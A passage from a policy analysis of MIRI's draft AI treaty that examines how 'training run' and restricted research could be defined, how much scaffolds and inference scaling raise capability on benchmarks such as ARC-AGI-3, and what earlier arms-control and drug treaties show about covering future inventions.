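Training the new model is a training run, but writing the solutions is not, and the drafts have no rule for adding the computation used to write them. Scher concedes that improvements to data may be hard to define in an agreement. Scher's possible remedies include limits on how much AI-written data developers use, which models may write it and what subjects it may cover. Inspectors could apply these limits without judging the prompts.

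### Results under the two definitions

The table gives the more reasonable answer where the wording is open to dispute.

| Technique | Changes a trained model's parameters? | Training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter in a separate file | Yes, though a developer could dispute it | Yes |
| Adapter merged into the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Trained soft prompt | Probably not | Probably |
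| Steering vector from averages, added during use | No | No |
| The same vector saved in the bias | Yes | No |
| Averaging two models | Yes | No, unless developers search for the best mix |
| Compression by rounding | Yes | No, unless developers retrain the model |
| Notes saved as text | No | No |
| Test-time training | Yes | Yes |
| K3's running matrix | No | No, though the wording is loose |
| Prompted model writes data for another | Not the writer's, but the other model's | Only the training on the data |

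Averaging or rounding parameters changes them without a training run, and so does saving a steering vector in the bias. The book draft could therefore restrict research into better ways of making these changes, while letting anyone use the existing ways without approval. Making a soft prompt, by contrast, probably counts as a training run, but research into better soft prompts may be exempt.

These mismatches seldom affect the FLOP limits, because most of the techniques need far less than 10^22 FLOP. They matter more for the research restrictions, which apply however little computation is used.

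### Other places to draw the line

Drafters could cover any optimisation, whether or not it changes a model's parameters. This rule would treat an adapter, a soft prompt and an optimised steering vector alike, wherever the developer stored them. But it would also cover a shop that tests 50 versions of its chatbot's instructions and keeps the one customers like best. It would miss simple averaging and rounding of parameters, and any prompting method that someone devised without a search.

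A rule against lasting changes would instead cover anything that persists after a conversation and affects later answers. It would exclude K3's running matrix and include saved adapters and steering vectors, but it would also include a chatbot's note that its user is vegetarian and every company's standing instructions to its customer-service bot. It would not cover test-time training if the program discarded its adjustments after each problem, no matter how much they had helped.

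The drafters could also count all the computing power spent on improving an AI system, by any technique, and exempt small amounts. This would cover large searches for better prompts and the writing of training data. An exemption below 10^22 FLOP would protect ordinary users, since that is enough for R1 to write roughly 140 million thousand-token answers. But inspectors would have to decide what each computation was for. If a company tried two prompts on millions of customers, the same answers would serve customers and help the company choose a prompt. Safety tests would also count if developers used the results to correct a model's faults. A computing total also would not help officials decide whether a paper describing a new prompting method was restricted research.

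The parameter line is more practical than any of these because it protects ordinary users regardless of their intent. Drafters could fix its worst anomalies by treating any numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal calculation as parameters, wherever the developer stores them. They would have to state that this includes the vectors in a soft prompt but not ordinary text, images or other input from users. The definition would then cover adapters, soft prompts and steering vectors but still exempt typed prompts and saved notes. Safety researchers use steering vectors to study and correct models, so they would need an exemption that neither draft's research rules provide.

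Even a better definition of parameters would leave developers free to improve results by using more computing power on each answer. OpenAI's o1 model scored higher on a mathematics competition with more post-training, and also with more computing power at the time of answering, according to results reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. GovAI points out that inference (running a model to produce answers) doesn't need the large, centralised data centres that big pre-training runs need, so some of this improvement could take place where inspectors aren't looking.

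## How much a model can improve with its parameters unchanged

The MIRI drafts exempt improvements to a finished model's prompts and scaffolds. How much this exemption weakens the drafts depends on how much capability those improvements add. If they add a lot, and go on adding more every year, developers could keep raising capability without training anything.

### Prompting and fine-tuning in 2023

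*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed 14 techniques for improving a model after pre-training. For most of them, it estimated a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. The estimates came from published results, not new experiments, and relied on cases where a model using the technique beat a larger model that didn't use it, so many of them are minimums. Most of the techniques had an estimated gain above 5, and some above 20.

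Those headline figures mix techniques that MIRI's definition covers with others that it exempts. The table separates some of the main ones.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
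| Scaffold that plans, remembers and retries (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training a verifier to choose among 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training the model to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

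The three techniques that need no training did about as well as most of the others. A ninefold gain would let a model trained at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. But each estimate applies only to particular tests, and Davidson and colleagues warn that extra training compute usually brings broader improvements than a prompt does.

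Nobody can get these particular gains again. In 2023 users had to ask a model to think step by step, and companies have since trained their models to do it unasked. Davidson and colleagues did not establish how much the techniques improve a model when combined, or how the gains change as models get bigger, though they noticed that many of the techniques only work once a model is large enough.

### Prompts found by search

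People wrote most of the prompts in that review by hand. Software can now search for better ones, and *GEPA* (2025) compared such a search with reinforcement learning. GEPA starts with a simple prompt, runs the model on practice problems and has a model read the transcripts and explain what went wrong. It then rewrites the prompt to fix the problem and tests the new version. It keeps a varied pool of prompts, including ones that are best on only a few problems, so that it can combine the lessons in them.

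Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, by 6% on average and by up to 20%. It also needed up to 35 times fewer attempts at the practice problems, which would mean about 700 where GRPO used 24,000. One plausible reason is that GRPO reduces each attempt to a score, which contains much less information than a written explanation of a mistake.

This result complicates a treaty because GEPA, unlike GRPO, is plainly not a training method. But the comparison involved only a small amount of training. Companies now run reinforcement learning on a vastly larger scale, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, and GEPA's advantage over reinforcement learning with 24,000 attempts does not show that a better prompt could replace training on that scale. A prompt tuned for one task may also be useless for the next, while reinforcement learning on many tasks can improve a model's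 general skills.

### Lessons saved as text

A scaffold can also let a model learn from experience by keeping a written record. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take more than 10,000 actions. They started with an ordinary coding agent, a scaffold that lets a model read files and write and run programs, and added a log in which the software records every observation, action and result. The model can search the log with code at any time.

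Each agent played five games in a row and kept its log throughout. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would win. With GPT-5.6, the best score in five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. With Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%. The best score tends to rise with more games through luck alone, so the evidence for learning is the gap between the agents with and without the log, which was small in the first game and grew afterwards. However, all five games started from the same random seed, so some of what the model learned may have been about one particular dungeon.

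Simon Frieder's entry for the 2026 ARC Prize, a contest in solving unfamiliar puzzles and games, shows how hard it is to find a system that improves without any change to its parameters. Frieder (2026) explains in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that the system learns each new game only through its context and its own files, where it records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for games, using one workstation graphics card for nine hours. But to fit the model on that card, Frieder removed some of its experts, rounded the rest to three bits and retrained it to limit the damage. In each part of the contest, one of the selected entries also used parameters trained with reinforcement learning.

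### The ARC-AGI-3 results

The games in that contest belong to ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. If a typical person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, its score for the level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

so a model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more. The foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps a semi-private set for official tests.

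With the same parameters, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers ARC Prize's test of an earlier version, explains how the setups differ. Under the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a condensed version. ARC Prize separately tested Astra's ability to write and run its own programs, in Fox and colleagues' scaffold.

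OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for only about 40 boards of 4,096 cells each. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. It now reports scores both with and without such settings.

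| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Even the ranking of models can depend on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, with 81.2%, but on a different setup, ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, behind Astra's 100%. Officials who tested models under a treaty would have the same difficulty ranking them.

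These gaps are a poor measure of what scaffolds can add to a model. The adapted setup mostly stops the software from throwing away what Astra has already worked out, and gives it no new information about the game. OpenAI also trains its models to continue from their earlier reasoning and from condensed conversations, so part of the benefit comes from training, which MIRI's definition covers.

Fox and colleagues' experiments on the 25 public games are more informative, because the agent they started from could already run code and keep notes. Adding the full log raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points across three models, with GPT-5.5 rising from 24.0% to 41.2%. When GPT-5.5 could read the log but not search it or run code, it scored only 23.1%. Adding search raised this to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. The log therefore helped a model much more if it could program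 well, a skill that comes from training.

Other groups have reported nearly perfect scores on the public games with models that did badly on the official test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% officially, but NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% with the same model in its AVO scaffold. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler scaffold, which builds on the work of Fox and colleagues and has code that anyone can download. The official score comes from the semi-private games, which seem to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on those and 13.3% on the public ones with the same setup. Scaffold designers can also practise on the public games.

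Scores also depend on the rules for counting attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 play first, used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. When Fox and colleagues rescored those runs with a limit of 500 actions per game, the score fell from about 99% to 84.4%.

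New parameters have made at least as much difference as new scaffolds. On the standard setup, OpenAI's best score on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol. In Fox and colleagues' scaffold, with the same limit of 500 actions, GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% counting the best of five attempts at each game, while Fable 5 scored 82.1% counting the best of two.

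### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Inference scaling means spending more computing power on each answer. A model can reason for longer, or it can try several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 20 attempts give it a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 give it more than 99%. This only helps if someone can tell which attempt worked. A program that has to pass a set of tests is easy to check, but a plan for a scientific study isn't. More attempts also don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

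ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum, although it oddly scored 35.2% with effort set to none. With the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. Longer reasoning seems to have largely made up for lost memory, though scores so close to 100% could also hide a real benefit.

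Much of a model's ability to use extra time comes from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. During training, its score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. MIRI's definition covers improvements to this kind of training, but not the use of models that have already learned to use extra time.

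Thresholds based on training compute rest on the assumption that a model's ability is settled once training ends. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that if ability also depends on how much compute people use for each answer, a model trained below the threshold could, with enough inference, do what regulators expected only from models above it. In his original essay for Forethought, published in February 2025, he warned that rapid growth in inference could "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds".

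These methods use very little computing power compared with training. If R1 made 100 attempts at a problem and wrote 100,000 tokens each time, it would use about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about 1/14,000 of the lowest threshold in the MIRI drafts, and no limit on training runs could be set low enough to cover it.

Parts of Ord's argument are reassuring. If a model is only at its best when people spend heavily on each answer, few of those who download or steal its parameters could afford to use it that way. In the October version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says this would "somewhat" lower the importance of models with downloadable parameters. The first AI to match human workers might also be too expensive to use widely at first, which would soften its impact. Both points suggest that tracking chips would remain useful even if training thresholds did not,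 because someone with 16 unmonitored H100s can run a capable model but not a million copies of it.

### Old ability or new ability

Whether scaffolds will keep producing gains depends partly on what they do. Some bring out an ability the model already has, as when a prompt tells it to check its arithmetic. Those gains should run out once people find good ways to use the model. Other scaffolds add something the model lacked, such as a calculator, a search engine or a file of lessons from earlier attempts, and it's much less clear where the gains from these would stop.

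It is hard to tell by experiment whether a scaffold has created a new ability or only made an existing one more reliable. Researchers can let the model try a problem thousands of times without the scaffold, and count the ability as existing if it ever succeeds. But a model assigns some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce almost anything, and the result depends on where researchers decide to stop. One success in a million attempts is of no practical use, and a scaffold that made the model succeed every time would in effect have created an ability.

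The size of the improvement also depends on which setup is the baseline. Keeping Astra's reasoning raised its score by 37 percentage points over ARC Prize's standard setup. OpenAI's own products already keep the reasoning, so there was no improvement over how people use Astra there.

Astra's own tools also make it harder to separate the abilities a model gets from training from those it gets from its tools. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols. Astra's training gave it the ability to write these programs, but they do searches that it might be unable to do reliably without them. A weaker model given the same files could play better than it could on its own.

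### A test with a frozen model

Researchers could measure the trend directly by keeping one model fixed and rerunning it with each year's best scaffolds. The model should have downloadable parameters, because a company can alter a model on its own servers without telling anyone. It should also belong to a family of models trained at several sizes with the same methods, so that researchers can convert any gain into an equivalent amount of training compute.

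Each year, independent evaluators would collect the leading scaffolds and give their designers a few weeks to adapt them to the old model. They would then run these and all earlier scaffolds on new hidden tasks, which would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is no longer hard enough, since the best official score rose from 0.51% at its launch in March to 100% by November.

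Every scaffold would get the same computing power per task, at perhaps three levels, because a new scaffold might otherwise score higher just by using more. No scaffold could call a newer model. The evaluators should run a separate version of the test in which newer models may write the prompts and notes, because that text could contain knowledge the frozen model never had. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the progress would continue if nobody were training better models.

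None of this needs to take years. Developers have been publishing scaffolds since 2023, so evaluators could now run four years' worth of them on a model from 2024.

There is already a very small comparison of different scaffolds on the same model. Symbolica released a scaffold called Arcgentica on the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it scored 39.0% on the public games under the current scoring rules. Fox and colleagues later got 42.4% from the same model with a much simpler scaffold. Nearly all of the improvement over the plain models of the time came with the first scaffold. The second added 3.4 points, which could be chance because scores vary a good deal from run to run. This looks more like a one-time gain than a steady trend, but the comparison covers only one model on one set of games over a few months.

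If a full test found the same pattern, governments could account for prompting by building a margin into the limits. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer" for companies deciding whether a model is safe to release. A continuing rise would be much harder to handle. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale, a gain of 0.1 units a year from scaffolds alone would have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 1.8 each year, or nearly 20 over five years. Governments could lower the limit on new training runs by the same factor, but the new scaffolds would also improve models people already have, which the lower limit wouldn't affect.

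## How earlier treaties and controls covered things not yet invented

A definition that includes future training methods has to use a few general words to cover inventions its drafters could not describe. Governments have used such words in rules about poisons, germs, refrigerants, missile defences, drugs and spyware. Inventors later produced most of what the drafters had worried about, so there is a record of how well each kind of wording worked.

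### Rules about purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists specific chemicals, but its ban isn't limited to them. Article II, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the type and quantity suit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and law enforcement. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made.

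Two poisonings have tested how the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals it doesn't list. In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in the English city of Salisbury, and his daughter fell ill from a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. No Novichok was on the convention's lists at the time, but using one as a weapon was still illegal, as *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) points out.

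The second case concerns the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The lists include only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but the general rule covers epibatidine because it can kill.

Russia denied the poisoning, and its representative also claimed that toxins "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW" because they belong under the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026). The argument is weak, since a toxin is also a chemical, and the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms that both conventions apply. But Russia had a reason to make it, because the biological convention has no inspectors and its only formal complaint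 process goes through the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains. A dispute over how to classify a weapon can therefore decide who may investigate it, even when the weapon is illegal under every possible classification.

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, also defines what it bans by purpose. It prohibits biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. In 1973 scientists showed that they could splice genes from one organism into another. The convention's members did not have to amend it, and they have since confirmed at their review conferences that it covers such advances. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, ran a huge secret weapons programme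 that included genetically modified germs.

Both conventions ban a product, however it is made. They are good precedents for MIRI's ban on developing superintelligence "by any means", but much weaker ones for restricting methods. If drafters copied the chemical convention's permitted purposes into a rule on training methods, the rule would permit almost everything, because nearly everyone who works on such methods is doing industrial or academic research. The chemical convention can permit research because inspectors can also ask about quantities, and a laboratory would struggle to justify holding a tonne of nerve agent. Inspectors couldn't apply the same test to a training method such as an optimiser, because it has no quantity to check.

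### Lists that governments can update

A general ban gives inspectors little idea where to look, so the chemical convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. Governments must declare any they hold and let the OPCW inspect the facilities.

Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them off the original list. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of nerve agent. The second fear would be stronger for AI, because an accurate description of a training method may be all a competent programmer needs to use it, while someone who reads the name of a nerve agent still has to make it.

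After the Salisbury attack, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks, and Russia proposed five other additions. Under the convention's simplified procedure for such changes, a recommendation by the OPCW's Executive Council stands unless a member objects within 90 days. Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so the question went to a conference of all the members. Russia dropped the one group of chemicals that the OPCW's staff thought did not meet the criteria, and the conference adopted the rest by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

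The Western proposal is the best example of a list that covers things nobody has made. It described each family by a fixed core with four variable positions, each of which could hold a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, counts the possibilities. There are 879 such chains, including branched ones. Two of the positions can also hold a single hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options each, and the other two are interchangeable. The number of molecules is therefore

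880 × 880 × (879 × 880 / 2) ≈ 3 × 10^11

That is 300 billion, even without counting chains that form rings. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules.

One of the other new entries named a single molecule. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this left a loophole for closely related chemicals, and that the list omitted a related family. That August, about ten weeks after the new list took effect, Navalny was poisoned and survived. OPCW (2020) reported that the nerve agent resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on the list. Its resemblance to both suggests that it may have come from the missing family. Kelle concludes that no list, "no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

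The gap in the list did not make the poisoning legal, because the general ban still applied. In MIRI's treaty, only the research restrictions forbid someone from inventing a more efficient optimiser, so if the definition of restricted research misses a method, work on that method is lawful. A mistake in the definition would therefore have worse consequences than a mistake in Schedule 1.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has separate procedures for tightening a limit and for adding a substance. At their regular meetings, governments can adjust the limits on substances already listed, by a special majority if they can't reach consensus. The adjustment normally binds every member six months after formal notification. In 1990 governments used this power to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, into a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992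 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The protocol had encouraged companies to develop HFCs, which replaced many CFCs. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first proposed adding them in 2009 and agreed to do so at Kigali in 2016. The amendment took effect in 2019, and China joined it in 2021 and the United States in 2022. A ban on named training methods would similarly encourage companies to develop substitutes that the ban didn't cover.

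A FLOP threshold resembles a limit on CFCs, because governments only have to change a number they have already agreed to measure. A new training method resembles HFCs, which the Montreal Protocol did not cover until it was amended. The MIRI drafts would let the treaty's own bodies handle both without ratification, which is closer to the chemical convention's procedure than to the Montreal Protocol's. Those bodies would still need to act much faster than either precedent, since several recent methods went from publication to use in a leading model in three to nine months.

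### A clause for future missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. Article II defined such a defence as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III allowed a few fixed installations on land. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

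The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors, so they added Agreed Statement D. Under it, specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles" would be "subject to discussion" and then to agreement.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Statement D would have been unnecessary if Article II already covered future technology. He concluded that Article II covered only missiles, launchers and radars, so Article V did not ban developing or testing space lasers, and the United States would need Soviet agreement only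 to deploy them.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected this reading, and so did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the negotiating record. In their view, the word "currently" showed that the three components were examples from 1972. Statement D still had a purpose, because it dealt with new kinds of fixed, land-based systems, which Article III might otherwise have seemed to allow. This is the better reading, since Sofaer's makes "currently" redundant. The Reagan administration insisted that the broad reading was legally correct but said it would follow the narrow one as a matter of policy. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

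Statement D was meant to close a gap, but lawyers used it as evidence that the gap existed. The last sentence of MIRI's definition, "New methods may be created in the future", has a similar weakness because it doesn't say that the treaty covers those methods. The words "includes but is not limited to" make it fairly clear that the treaty is meant to cover them, but drafters could remove the doubt by adding that new methods are covered from the day someone devises them.

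Statement D also left the limits to be agreed later, so either government could block any limit on lasers by not agreeing to it. Either could similarly let an emergency research restriction lapse under the draft in MIRI's report.

### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

Some chemists design new drugs specifically to avoid lists of banned substances. In the 1980s, American chemists sold "designer drugs", made by slightly altering banned molecules. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which covers any substance intended for human consumption whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest categories. Most courts also require prosecutors to show that the substance has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claimed it did.

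The act gives no measure of similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), the defendants had sold a stimulant called AET. Chemists disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to that of two listed hallucinogens, and a federal judge in Colorado dismissed the charges because the law was too vague as applied to AET. Most other courts have upheld the act. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. This requirement protects people who make an honest mistake, but it doesn't help a chemist determine in advance which molecules are too similar.

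DeepSeek's GRPO would produce the same kind of trial, because experts could disagree about whether PPO without its critic is still substantially PPO.

A rule that covers only methods similar to known ones would also miss the discoveries that MIRI's researchers fear most. A ban on LSTMs "and substantially similar architectures", for example, would not have covered the transformer, because its structure was very different.

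The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 defines drugs by their effect rather than their resemblance to known drugs. It bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, then exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Even this definition produced a borderline case before the law came into force, when the government's scientific advisers concluded that "poppers" were not covered because they act on the blood vessels and reach the brain only indirectly. MIRI's book draft takes the same approach, since it restricts any improvement to a method that makes AI more capable or efficient. But Parliament could list the everyday substances it wanted to exempt in a short schedule, while a list of everyday statistical and machine-learning methods would be far longer and would need constant additions.

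### Intrusion software

The closest precedent for AI methods is an export control on software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should face export controls. Each country then writes its own rules. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added "intrusion software" to its list.

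The definition of intrusion software covers software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs instructions from outside. The members chose to control the technology for developing intrusion software and the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, but not the software itself.

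Security researchers objected that this described their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often proves it by writing a small program that takes control of the browser, which means changing its execution path. Explaining the technique to the browser's maker in another country could require an export licence. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015, Google replied that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the complexity of the controls. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and went back to renegotiate instead of adopting the rule.

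In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and narrowed the software entry to focus on tools that command and control intrusion software. The correction had taken four years, and American rules based on the new text did not take effect until 2022.

The drafters knew exactly which products they wanted to control and described them accurately, but their definition failed because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. AI research has the same problem, since a better way to train a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more capable.

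The exemption for vulnerability disclosure is worth copying, though it would work less well for AI research. Vulnerability disclosure is easy to recognise because the researcher sends particular information to the people who can fix the flaw. A treaty could similarly exempt safety researchers who send a restricted method only to the technical body or to approved evaluators. However, most safety research is published, and anyone can use it to build a more capable model.

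Wassenaar's controls also exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. The same exemptions in an AI treaty would leave most of the methods it is meant to restrict uncontrolled, because researchers usually announce them in papers. American controls without these exemptions would face the free-speech objections that courts raised to the old encryption controls.

### Where AI methods differ

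It is possible to write a family definition for optimisers in the style of the Novichok entries, with a fixed core and a variable part:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × f(slopes so far)

Here *f* can be any function, so the formula covers Adam, Muon and countless optimisers that nobody has invented yet. But if *f* returns the latest slope, the formula describes the most basic optimiser, which mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century.

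Defining Novichoks broadly did little harm. According to Kelle, the OPCW's scientific advisers looked for commercial sources and uses of the chemical families they reviewed and found none. Every broad family of training methods, however, has many legitimate users, so drafters would have to identify the dangerous part of the family. An optimiser is dangerous because it is efficient at large scale, and that efficiency does not appear in its formula.

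A molecule also has one structure, which two laboratories can determine independently and compare with the treaty's description. Kelle notes that even this is difficult for officials who aren't chemists. A training method has no single structure. Moonshot fixed a problem with attention scores by changing the optimiser, while DeepSeek fixed the same problem by changing the architecture. Programmers can also write the same method in many ways.

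Examining a method does not reveal its purpose. When investigators found a nerve agent in a perfume bottle near Salisbury, they could infer what it was for. But an optimiser on a company's server could be intended for weather forecasts, a chatbot or superintelligence, and might serve all three.

The timing of a ban matters more when the banned thing can be copied. If governments are late to add a chemical to a list, people still have to manufacture it, and inspectors can look for the factory, the stocks and the ingredients. A published training method is freely available everywhere, so a late ban can have much effect only where using the method requires something scarce, such as many chips. This is a reason to prefer MIRI's approved-techniques list, which applies to large training runs, over its restrictions on research.

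Family definitions could work for a narrow class of methods that, like nerve agents, have few legitimate uses, such as techniques for disguising a training run as ordinary inference. The report draft already restricts methods whose purpose is to evade its thresholds, and a government that found such a technique would have good evidence of its purpose. Family definitions would be less suitable for training across scattered chips, because companies have commercial reasons to do it.

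### Terms whose meaning changes

International law supports open-ended treaty terms more than the missile-defence dispute might suggest. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Judges have had to decide whether to use the ordinary meaning at the time of signing or the meaning today.

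An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for purposes of "comercio". Nicaragua argued that the word meant only trade in goods, as it had in 1858, and so did not cover carrying tourists. In 2009 the International Court of Justice ruled that it did cover carrying tourists. The court presumes that governments intend the meaning of a generic term to evolve when they use it in a treaty meant to last indefinitely.

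A trade dispute the same year involved a new technology, the sale of music over the internet. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it made commitments about "sound recording distribution services". China later argued that these covered only physical products such as CDs. The WTO's Appellate Body held that they also covered online sales, because the terms were generic enough that what they applied to could change over time.

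"Methods used in AI development" is at least as generic as "commerce", and MIRI's agreement has no fixed end date. A court would therefore very probably apply the phrase to methods invented after signing, even if the agreement did not include its sentence about new methods. The list of examples would not limit the definition to methods that existed in 2025.

Evolving interpretation helps less with terms that were unclear from the start. It can extend "methods" to a new kind of attention, but it can't settle whether a finding about the best size for a model is a method at all, or whether a 30% saving is "dramatic". It also requires someone to rule on the meaning. Costa Rica waited four years for its ruling, and no court ever considered Agreed Statement D. Drafters can provide for interpretation in the treaty itself. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes AI agents designed to obey treaties,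 discusses giving such agreements their own interpretative rules and a body to settle disputes.

Under Article 31, interpreters must also consider agreements the parties make after signing, and later practice that shows they agree on what the treaty means. If the United States and China both knowingly allowed their companies to develop a certain kind of method for several years, either could cite this as evidence that the treaty does not restrict the method. The technical body would therefore have to object early, even to methods that seemed harmless, or risk letting the definition narrow.

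A government might argue that a large enough breakthrough had caused the whole treaty to lapse. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes, sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke suggests that one likely trigger would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the member countries. If a new training method gave it that chance, MIRI's sentence about future methods would be useful after all, because a government that had signed it could hardly claim that such a method was unforeseen. Under the report draft, that government could still leave by giving 12 months' notice.

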